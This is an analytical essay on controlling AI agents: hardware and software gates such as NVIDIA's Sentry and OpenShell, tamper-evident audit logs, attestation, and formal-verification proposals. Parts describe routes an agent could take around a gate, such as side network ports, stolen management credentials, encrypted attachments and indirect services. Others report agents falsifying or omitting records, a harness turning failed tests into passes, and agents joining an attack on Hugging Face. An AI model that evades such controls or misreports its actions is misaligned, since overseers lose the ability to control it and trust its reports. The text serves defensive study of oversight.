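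Most of the claims about the platform come from NVIDIA. While OpenShell was in early preview, NVIDIA wrote that an agent could not override policies or leak private data "even if compromised". That can be true only if the kernel and the supervisor work correctly and the policy doesn't permit the leak. According to Mascellino, NVIDIA also claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. NVIDIA's description suggests that this is how long Sentry takes to respond after it detects a violation. Detection could take much longer if each of the agent's actions looks harmless on its own.

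*Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* (Kobie, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Supporting it would require recreating the attack with the platform in place, and nobody seems to have published such a test. As of early December 2026, there also seems to be no independent security test of Sentry. The cloud company CoreWeave has tested the platform's processors, but its results concern speed. More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, which shows interest in it but not that it withstands attacks.

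The security company Trend Micro calls OpenShell's use of an external policy "a genuine architectural win", but objects that OpenShell doesn't inspect what agents send each other through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. NVIDIA's current page does list checks on MCP traffic. Those checks may not solve the other problem Trend Micro raises, that one compromised agent can mislead every agent that relies on its output.

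### Can an agent get around the hardware?

Sentry can block only actions that pass through the DPU, so the claim that an agent can't bypass it is true only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Anderson required this of a reference monitor. Whether Sentry meets the requirement depends on the wiring and configuration of the whole installation.

Traffic could bypass the BlueField-4, NVIDIA's data processing unit (DPU), through a second network card or a maintenance port. WWT, a company that installs such systems, writes that all Ethernet traffic between racks passes through a BlueField-4. This doesn't include data that graphics processors exchange over their own direct links. NVIDIA has extended the DPU's control to some of a server's other network cards, which should close part of the gap.

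A request that passes through the DPU can have effects beyond it. Suppose the agent is allowed to submit jobs to the company's automation service, which can send email from another server. Sentry can check the request to the automation service, but not the email, because the email leaves by a different route. To control what the agent can email, an administrator would have to restrict the jobs it submits as well as its own email.

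Inspecting traffic also doesn't reveal its purpose. A request for 5,000 customer records looks the same whether the agent needs them for a monthly report or intends to pass them on. If the agent encrypts a file before attaching it to a message, Tower may decrypt the connection but not the file. Administrators could block every attachment that Tower can't read, but that would also block harmless ones. Inspecting traffic therefore doesn't justify NVIDIA's claim that Sentry validates whether an agent follows its "designed intent".

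NVIDIA's summary also mentions AI models that look for changes in an agent's behaviour. These are fallible judges, as in Ray's experiments, but a design rule in NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* limits the harm they can do. Risk signals may reduce an agent's permissions but never add to them. If P is the set of actions that the fixed rules permit and F is the set that a judge flags, the gate allows only

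P \ F,

the actions in P that aren't in F. A judge that misses an attack leaves the fixed rules as strict as before, while one that is too suspicious interferes with legitimate work.

An agent that administers servers could also change Sentry's rules without attacking the DPU if it obtained credentials for the DPU's management software. NVIDIA provides this software for updating and managing thousands of DPUs remotely. Processors can have design flaws that let programs cross boundaries the hardware is supposed to enforce, and some of these flaws are hard to fix after manufacture.

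*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* is more cautious than NVIDIA's product pages. It says that enforcement is "not infallible" and that a policy can be wrong, and it treats any route around the controls as an architectural defect. That is a sensible standard for designers, but customers can't tell from it whether a particular installation has such a defect.

### Why a second gate can still be worth having

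Separate hardware can be useful even if an agent can bypass it. An agent that takes over the kernel may be able to send data without restriction if OpenShell is the only safeguard, but adding Sentry means the agent also has to find a fault in the DPU or a route around it.

The benefit depends on how independent the two gates are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of defeating each gate. If the failures are independent, it defeats both in 1 case in 10,000. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a shared fault that opens both, such as the same mistake in both sets of rules, the total is

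0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1 case in 900. The second gate still makes a successful attack about nine times less likely than one gate with a 1% failure rate. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so improving either gate on its own would make little difference. An organisation that copies one set of rules to both gates, or has one administrator account for both, gives up some of the protection it has paid for.

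A second gate could also help when the first one is out of date. According to the OpenShell manual, a supervisor that can't fetch new settings keeps the last ones that worked. If a user revoked an agent's access during such a failure, the agent would apparently keep its old permissions until the connection returned. An administrator who could still reach the DPU could cut the agent off there.

Sentry meets Anderson's requirement of tamper resistance better than a gate on the agent's own processor, but it has a weaker claim to meeting his requirement that the mechanism be small enough to check completely. It runs a general-purpose network proxy called Envoy, a policy engine, memory inspection and AI models on top of the DPU's operating system, and nobody seems to have proved that this combination works correctly. A small gate on seL4 would have a much better-verified foundation, but it would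 share a processor with the agent unless the designer also put it on separate hardware.

### Cost and correcting mistakes

Software gates are far easier to adopt. Anyone can install OpenShell on a laptop with a couple of commands, and it works with existing agents such as Claude Code. Sentry requires a server with a BlueField-4, so it doesn't protect the many agents that run on developers' own computers. Among the alternatives, CHERI requires a new kind of processor and recompiled software, and seL4 requires engineers to divide a system into compartments or run Linux inside one of them.

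The delay from inspecting traffic may be small. In *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField*, the networking company Tetrate reports that one core of the older BlueField-3 handled 13.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic per second when special circuits did the encryption, and 6.6 when they didn't. At those speeds, a 5-megabyte message takes about 3 or 6 milliseconds, while a language model may need seconds to answer. But Tetrate's test didn't involve Sentry, whose rules and AI models could add to the delay.

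Mistakes in a software gate are usually easy to correct. An administrator can change OpenShell's network rules while an agent is working. The file and process rules stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, so correcting them interrupts the agent, but nobody can loosen them during a task.

Much of Sentry is software that administrators can update remotely, although NVIDIA describes its enforcement as "in-silicon". It should therefore be almost as easy to correct as OpenShell, but an attacker with the right credentials could change it just as easily. The analogue boards in Guarded Swarms are harder for an attacker to change but also harder to correct, because someone has to adjust or replace the circuit on every drone.

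## What records let an outsider check what an agent did?

An outsider can check an agent's actions only against records that the agent and the people who run it could not have falsified. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the invented example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March, the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, and the mail gateway's log records the delivery. But the authorisation server, which issues the firm's permissions, has no record of an approval for this email.

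An auditor of such a case needs to establish:

- which model, code and rules were running
- what the agent proposed, including details such as the recipient
- what the gate allowed
- who approved the action, and whether the approval covered those details
- whether anyone has changed or removed any records.

Zhao asks the firm to settle four things before anyone opens a log: the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The firm's statement then narrows to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March was covered by an approval for that recipient and file.

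One email can refute this claim, and the email of 6 March does if the server's log is complete, because a complete log would contain any approval. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs evidence about every such email. If the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, the auditor can't decide either way and should report which record is missing. The EU AI Act requires some systems to keep logs, but Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

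### Why a chained log needs an outside witness

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. Suppose a log has three entries: e₁ is the agent's proposal, e₂ is a person's decision and e₃ is the delivery. Their fingerprints are

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

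h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

If someone changes e₂ from "refused" to "approved", it no longer matches h₂. If they then recompute h₂ to match, h₃ becomes wrong because it depends on h₂. An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

But someone who deletes e₃ and h₃ leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. Someone who controls the whole log can also change e₂ and recompute everything after it. An outside party can detect either change only if it already holds a copy of h₃. If the firm sends the log's latest fingerprint to that party every minute, it can secretly alter only the entries from the last minute. Signatures don't replace the outside party if the firm holds the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) accepts that the auditor still has to trust an operator who runs the log.

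Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, is left. With a million entries, an auditor needs about 20 hashes to confirm that an entry is in the log. Early versions of the recorder in *NovaFabric* (2026) duplicated the last item whenever a level had an odd number of items, so the logs [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] had the same root. The recorder now stores the number of entries with each root.

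These checks take little time. NovaFabric checks a log of a million entries in about 1.9 seconds, although its developers had to withdraw a target of 0.2 seconds that no release had met. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking each action in advance and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### An unaltered record can still be false

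A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a program that runs coding agents, and making aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. When Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another widely used program, as released, in 19 of 28 runs its records lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

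Reading records more carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether someone has altered them. One language model identified 49% of the records that researchers had altered, but also flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

Zhao proves that the agent's log can't be enough. In March, the agent could send two approved emails, or it could send those two plus an unapproved third that it leaves out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second case. Signing the log wouldn't reveal the omission, because the third email has no entry to sign.

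An outsider can check an agent's own record against a second log that the agent doesn't write. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program outside the agent's software, where it recorded all traffic with the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared this log with the agent's record. Anything only in the outside log was an omission, and anything only in the agent's record was an invention or alteration. In 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 planted changes without a false alarm. The outside log needed to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checked.

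An operator could still rewrite the outside log, so Dai and colleagues also obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every copy matched. They then tested a harder case, in which the agent's software changed a failed test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic contained the same false result, but the log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

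### Signed receipts and AgentBound

The service that receives an agent's request can also keep its own record of it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a log that independent witnesses also sign. The agent's operator can't remove the receipt. But the log is complete only if every service the agent uses issues receipts.

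AgentBound, a framework by Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, produces receipts at the gate instead. Before each action, the gate consults three sources:

- The delegation defines what the agent may access and spend.
- The constitution is a set of rules that the owner has signed, such as when to ask a person.
- The site contract describes what the action does on the target website, including whether anyone can reverse it.

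Each source gives a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In the paper's example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this, but version 3 of the owner's constitution requires a review, so the launch must wait for human approval.

For agents that run on a schedule with no person present, the owner signs a standing delegation that sets the agent's maximum scope, timetable and expiry date but can't itself authorise an action. Before each run, the system uses it to create a short-lived delegation that contains the hash of the current constitution. If the owner tightens the rules on Tuesday, Wednesday's run must follow the new version, and an auditor can confirm which version applied.

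The receipt contains the action, the verdicts and references to the exact versions of the rules. The agent signs it, and the gate then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. An auditor can check the signatures, fetch the rules and recompute the verdicts. Recomputing them works because the rules are deterministic, even though the model isn't.

The recomputed verdict is reliable only if the recorded inputs are accurate. If the constitution allows refunds when the agent's confidence is above 0.9, and the agent falsely reports 0.95, the auditor's calculation will also allow the refund. The example receipt records that the campaign needed human approval, but not whether anyone gave it. And if the agent can act without going through the gate, there will be no receipt. Kaul and colleagues assume that this can't happen and that nobody has compromised the gate or its keys. They have designed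 a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't yet published results.

### Proving which code was running

A receipt identifies the rules, but an auditor may also need proof that the approved gate program was applying them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the operating system. It also supports remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes as a way to check a distant machine's software without visiting it. A typical check has four steps:

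1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code and data it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a random number, called a nonce.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.

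The nonce prevents the operator from sending an old report. An auditor who arrives a month after an incident can't run the check retroactively, so someone has to save the reports at the time. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) produces a report for each task. Each report combines measurements of the model, the data, the agent's policy, the user's request and the result, so the auditor can link an answer to the model that produced it.

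Attestation identifies code but does not show that it is safe. A program with a dangerous bug can have just as valid a measurement as a correct one. *Proof of Execution* (2026) points out that even an attested program can carry out an unauthorised sequence of actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its assigned job. The result then depends on those limits being right.

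Many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. Attesting the agent's own computer provides no evidence about that model unless the provider attests it too. The auditor also has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have found flaws that weaken the isolation of trusted hardware, so a report from a machine with outdated firmware may be weak evidence.

### A design that attests its gate

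*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) combines attestation, machine-readable logs and a formal model of a gate that restricts what a language model can write while it is writing a command. Software turns the policy into a finite automaton, a simple machine that tracks what the model has written and lists which tokens may come next. The gate then sets the score of every other token to −∞, which gives it zero probability. In Sharma's example, a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a cancer drug from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and once the new rule is in force, the model can't write a higher dose.

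Attestation takes more than 200 milliseconds, so the TEE would confirm the policy's hash once every 60 seconds rather than before each action. Sharma calculates that agents taking 500,000 actions an hour could take about 8,194 under an old rule before the next check. An auditor could identify them afterwards, because for each action the gate signs a record containing the policy's hash, the attestation period and the verdict. The records use OSCAL, a format from the US standards agency NIST that compliance software can read.

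Sharma is inconsistent about where tokens are filtered, saying in one passage that the gate does it inside the TEE and in another that the graphics processor does it. The design treats the graphics processor as untrusted, so if the filter ran there, attesting the TEE would not prove that it ran. The gate also writes and signs the audit records, so an attacker who took it over could sign false ones. This weakens Sharma's argument that the records would remain reliable after such an attack because separate systems verify them. Sharma's target is for the gate to add less than a millisecond of delay, but this has not yet been measured on suitable hardware.

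### What a check of 1,738 states establishes

Sharma described the gate's logic in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's states and the steps between them. The model has one agent, three possible actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a referral to a person), a policy version capped at five, and a network that is either connected or cut off. A program called TLC explored the model and generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct. The gate did not permit an invalid action in any of these states.

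This check is stronger evidence than 324 tests because it covers every order in which the modelled events can happen. If TLC continued until it found nothing new, as seems likely from the figures, it also covers runs of any length, since a longer run can only revisit the same 324 states. It could reveal a design flaw such as the gate keeping an old permission after losing its connection. Sharma also appeals to the small-scope hypothesis, that most design errors already appear in small models.

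This model has only one agent, so it can't show mistakes that require two agents to act at once. Sharma also leaves out realistic conflicts between policy updates from different places. "Safe dose" and "unsafe dose" are only labels in the model, so the check doesn't establish that the real gate would recognise 0.8 as too high.

TLC also reported a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ that it mistook two different states for the same one. This figure does not measure the risk that a patient receives an unsafe dose.

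A TLA+ check covers a system's design but not the program that implements it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) partly closes this gap by turning rules checked in TLA+ into test sequences for the running software. Its TLA+ model includes a rule that nobody can change or remove a log entry. The tests cover only the sequences the developers chose, so they are weaker than a proof about the code.

### Replaying a run from its records

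In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) extends the replay of recorded inputs to software agents. The system saves every reply from a model or tool under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, the agent's program runs again and receives the saved replies. In strict mode, the replay stops at the first event that differs from the log. Nakajima's example has 671 events and 103 model calls, and replaying it requires no new model calls.

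A successful replay shows that the recorded replies lead to the recorded actions, but not that the model gave those replies. Asking the model again may not settle this, since its answer may vary. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often the actions match instead of promising an exact copy, and notes that some hosted models may no longer accept a temperature setting. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model. According to *AGNT2* (2026), an auditor can't prove a recorded answer false just by running a language model again. The provider's stored copies, like those Dai and colleagues obtained, are better evidence if the auditor can get them.

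The records must also be well organised. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test in which a language model audited 44 runs of a system that develops financial strategies. The auditor could replay all 44 decisions when the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, but none when the same files were in no particular order.

### An investigation by outsiders

Greenblatt and two METR researchers had to rely on agents' records when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. This was too much to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

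In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the record misrepresent what a command did. The cases investigators found were small tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out others they had missed. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators were independent and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They could examine only what the company gave them, though this was much more than most outsiders would receive.

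The transcripts helped explain why agents joined the attack, but even a complete log can't establish a model's reasons. It can preserve what the model wrote about them, which may differ from what produced the action. The same is true of people's stated reasons. Zhao also notes that an approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

### Keeping private data out of the log

A log detailed enough for an audit may contain customers' messages, medical details or passwords. Storing only hashes can limit this exposure. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default for the prompts it sends to a model and the responses it receives. If someone later produces a document, an auditor can confirm that the model received exactly that text, but can't recover a lost document from its hash.

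Hashes don't always hide short texts, because someone who suspects that an entry is a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the hashes. Adding secret random data before hashing prevents this. *aiAuthZ* (2026) instead encrypts the contents of each entry. The operator can later erase the contents without deleting the entry, so the hash chain still verifies, but an auditor can no longer read what was there.

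Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the firm's claim about March, these include each email's recipient, the hash of its attachment and the time it was sent. An auditor could match these with the approvals without reading the emails. But if a client later complained that an email had revealed a secret, the records couldn't show whether it had.

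## Does a proof about the boundary make the whole system safe?

A proof about the boundary makes the whole system safe only if everything the proof assumes is true. If a proof that a car can brake in time assumes a dry road, it doesn't apply on a wet one. Assume-guarantee reasoning tracks these dependencies by giving each part of the system a contract, which specifies what the part guarantees and under what assumptions.

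For the inspection drone, the contracts might be:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | No fog | Readings are accurate to within 0.5 metres |
| Motors | Battery charge above 20% | The motors carry out the gate's commands |
| Gate | Accurate readings, obedient motors and wind below 10 m/s | The drone stays at least 2 metres from every pylon |

The sensor's and motors' guarantees establish two of the gate's assumptions. But no part guarantees clear air, light wind or a charged battery, so the claim for the whole drone is that it stays clear of the pylons if all three conditions hold. In fog, the sensor could be wrong by 5 metres, and the drone could hit a pylon without any part breaking its contract.

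Contracts can also depend on each other. Suppose each of two drones has a contract that requires it to stay in its lane as long as the other does. Both could leave their lanes at once without violating either contract. To rule this out, each contract has to require its drone to stay in its lane at every moment, provided the other has done so up to that moment. Then neither drone can be the first to leave, so neither ever leaves.

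A proof about the boundary assumes that the finished program matches the model in the proof, which is easy to overlook. When Borghoff and colleagues simulated their Guarded Swarms design, one hazard they found was that the step releasing an approved action could run again and have a further effect. The proof that missions can't outnumber approvals assumes that each release uses up its approval, so it doesn't cover a program that runs the same release twice.

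### Why the weakest assumption sets the bound

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate fails once in a billion missions when its assumption about the environment is true, and that the assumption is false once in a thousand missions. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(gate fails while the assumption is true) + P(assumption is false)

P(harm) ≤ 0.000000001 + 0.001 ≈ 0.001.

The proof supports a bound of only about one in a thousand. Halving how often the assumption is false would halve this bound, but making the gate a thousand times more reliable would barely change it. With 20 assumptions, each false once in a thousand missions, the bound rises to about one in 50.

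The actual risk may be much lower than the bound. If one in a hundred missions with a false assumption ended in harm, the risk would be about one in 100,000. But the proof doesn't cover those missions, so an engineer would need evidence from them to show this. The engineer would also need about 3,000 missions in representative conditions, with no failure of the assumption, to establish the figure of one in a thousand with 95% confidence.

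### Bringing the world into the proof

Some researchers want the proof to cover the environment as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems safety guarantees that rest on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
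- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a drone, the specification might limit the probability of hitting a person to one in a million per flight. As alternatives to certainty, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

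They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance, pointing out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to include every possible future effect relevant to the specification. This would remove the need for a separate assumption about fog or wind, but the guarantee would depend on the much larger assumption that the model omits nothing important.

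*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof down to the hardware through proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Finding such a proof can be very hard, but a small program can check it with little computation, and a valid proof holds even if a hostile AI wrote it. Without one, graphics processors would not run code, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not act. Separate hardware-enforced rules would control who could change the specifications.

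Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this code to be ordinary programs rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods, and other tools would turn those methods into programs. They call this the only path to guaranteed control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, because even a very intelligent system can't do what is provably impossible.

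### Can a model of the world be good enough?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, parts of which nobody understands. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, another critic, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software was free of certain faults, but not that the lander would reach the surface safely or that no transistor would fail.

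Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies to Dickson's example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann argues that a model can be true without being exact. For instance, it might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always stays below 50, a proof based on the model holds whatever the exact value is. The car's designers would be doing the same if they always assumed a wet road.

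This reply works when someone knows a safe limit. But even the wet-road assumption is false on ice, and if the designers keep assuming less grip, the car will eventually hardly be able to move. Ammann accepts a similar tradeoff in biology. One of the post's proposals is to test whether any protein that a DNA sequence codes for could help a virus enter human cells. This test would rule out some useful gene therapies, and it would miss some dangers, such as genes for toxins that don't help viruses enter cells.

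In Omohundro's later, more modest version of the DNA proposal, a biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the machine would prove only that it makes nothing else. That rule is exact, like a list of approved email recipients. But the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and its members could be wrong.

The defenders also limit how far ahead a proof has to extend. In one version of Simplex, the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still recover after the next two steps. A monitor can also compare the world with the model and switch to the backup if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, argues that such monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. That seems too strong, because a monitor can usefully check the assumptions behind a guarantee. A fog detector, for example, could signal that the drone's proof no longer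 applies, though this further assumes that it would detect the fog in time.

### Harms that nobody can specify

A commenter on Dickson's post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that specifying what a program should do is much easier than specifying everything it must not cause. A proof can establish that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe the faults of every system the program might affect. This difficulty arises even in software, where every system has an exact description in principle.

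The commenter was answering Omohundro, who had argued that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. That would help the owner of a new database server, but it wouldn't protect old servers, and Omohundro expects a dangerous transition while those remain in use.

Social harms are even harder to rule out by proof. Dickson doubts that any chatbot will come with a proof that it never misinforms people. Ammann largely agrees that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends the approach for areas that people understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Checking whether a message is misleading would also require judging its meaning, and such judgements can be wrong, which also limits a gate on a software agent.

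Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates limit the approach to closed, well-understood areas when they discuss whether it is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they argue that it is important. The criticism is fair for the broadest claims. But Ammann doesn't claim to solve every AI risk, and making water or power systems harder to attack would be useful even if nobody could verify a chatbot.

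### Will AI-written proofs settle the argument?

The defenders' best evidence comes from software. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, into real vehicles. Ammann (2026) reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system.

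AI could remove much of that effort, and it has become far better at writing software and machine-checked proofs since Tegmark and Omohundro made their proposal. The proofs can be checked without trusting the AI, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests.

But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions true. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, more of the trust rests on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit these carefully. In the numerical example, better proofs would lower the gate's failure rate from one in a billion, but the environment's failure rate would still be one in a thousand.

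### What has become of ARIA's programme?

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is probably the largest public test of these ideas. It has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped that showing this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked its actions.

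ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025, it cancelled a strand to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to its proof tools. It later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity its main focus.

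In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director and considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs, and to try these tools on critical software. Its 2026 funding call has two tracks, one for teams that build verified components and one for teams that attack them.

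The programme has so far produced mostly foundational work. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA doesn't appear to have reported an AI system in everyday use with the kind of guarantee it first set out to demonstrate.

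ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress, not because it had failed to model the world, and it cancelled the phase that would have provided more evidence. The change therefore doesn't show that the critics were right about physical systems, though the new focus does favour problems in which much of the relevant world is code.

### Are three layers of contracts necessary?

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that any safe agent built on a language model needs three separate layers of contracts. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods.

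- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The operational layer checks whether current conditions are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way, and limits the robot's speed in a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path and limits the force of its arm.

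Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F mean that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees, then

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O).

With the paper's illustrative numbers, this is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857, so about one mission in seven would break a guarantee. If engineers know only how often each layer works on its own (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92), they can still be sure of at least

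0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

Another of the paper's formulas contains a mistake. The paper starts from 0.77, adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and presents the result, 0.83, as a lower bound. But this sum treats a mission as safe if all three layers fail, so 0.83 is an upper bound. The correct total is 0.826, which conflicts with 0.857. Both formulas should give the exact probability, so the illustrative inputs can't all be right. An organisation that used 0.83 as a guaranteed minimum would overstate its safety.

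The argument for three layers rests on when information becomes available. Checking the plan can't reveal that a corridor is blocked, and checking the corridor can't reveal that someone will step out a second later. This shows that checking only the original request can't be enough, but it doesn't show that there must be three separate layers.

Suppose the robot stands still, looks around, and then uses one gate to check both the request and its surroundings before it moves. A second component controls the movement. Nothing unauthorised can happen before the first check, so two stages seem to be enough. Bensalem and colleagues exclude this design by requiring the permission check to use only information from before the robot observes anything. But permission can depend on what the robot observes, such as whether a resident is asleep and might be disturbed by a visit.

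They could reply that the gate contains two layers, since they say a single component that performs the checks in stages has "implicitly" rebuilt their structure. That exception makes their claim much weaker, because it then requires only that an agent have several kinds of check at different times, not three separate modules. They do have a good practical reason to keep the layers separate, because an auditor can then test each one and measure how often it fails. Three layers also fit robots better than software. An agent that only sends email has no movement to control, so it is unclear what its functional layer would do.

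Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as targets, not certificates ready for use. Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probabilities, partly because each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones and one language model may cause several layers to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues also want contracts that weaken gradually instead of becoming worthless when an assumption is slightly wrong. For the car, braking at 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 lengthens the 40-metre braking distance to about 44 metres, so a 5-metre margin would be enough. It is much harder to measure how far a plan is from what a user meant.

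### How safe machines can fail together

Even if every agent keeps its own contract, the group can still cause harm. Suppose ten assistants each have a gate that limits transfers to Bob to $500 a day. Every gate can work correctly and the company can still send Bob $5,000 a day. A shared total would prevent this, but only if the gates check and update it one at a time. If the total is $300 and two gates read it at the same moment, both may allow a transfer of $200, which brings the total to $700.

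Agents can also mislead one another. Bensalem and colleagues limit their framework to single agents because its first layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, not whether messages from other agents are true. Several accurate but selective messages could lead an agent to a false conclusion even if none were malicious. Bensalem and colleagues suggest a fourth check that traces each instruction back to a person. This would help with forged authority, but not with misleading facts from an authorised source.

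In Guarded Swarms, the safety boards protect individual vehicles, not the swarm's plan. Borghoff and colleagues design the coordination layer to tolerate "limited deviations" when a board overrides a command. They don't expect a brief interruption to one vehicle to compromise the mission. This is plausible if one of six drones stops to avoid a wall, but less so if all six stop in the only exit.

*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (November 2026) shows in simulation how crowding can break the assumptions of a safety proof. The paper tests a filter that restricts each drone to moves that avoid collisions. In one set of experiments, all 720 runs without the filter ended in collisions, while none did with it. Across all 21,088 runs of the main controller, drones overlapped in five, each time by less than 1% of a drone's diameter.

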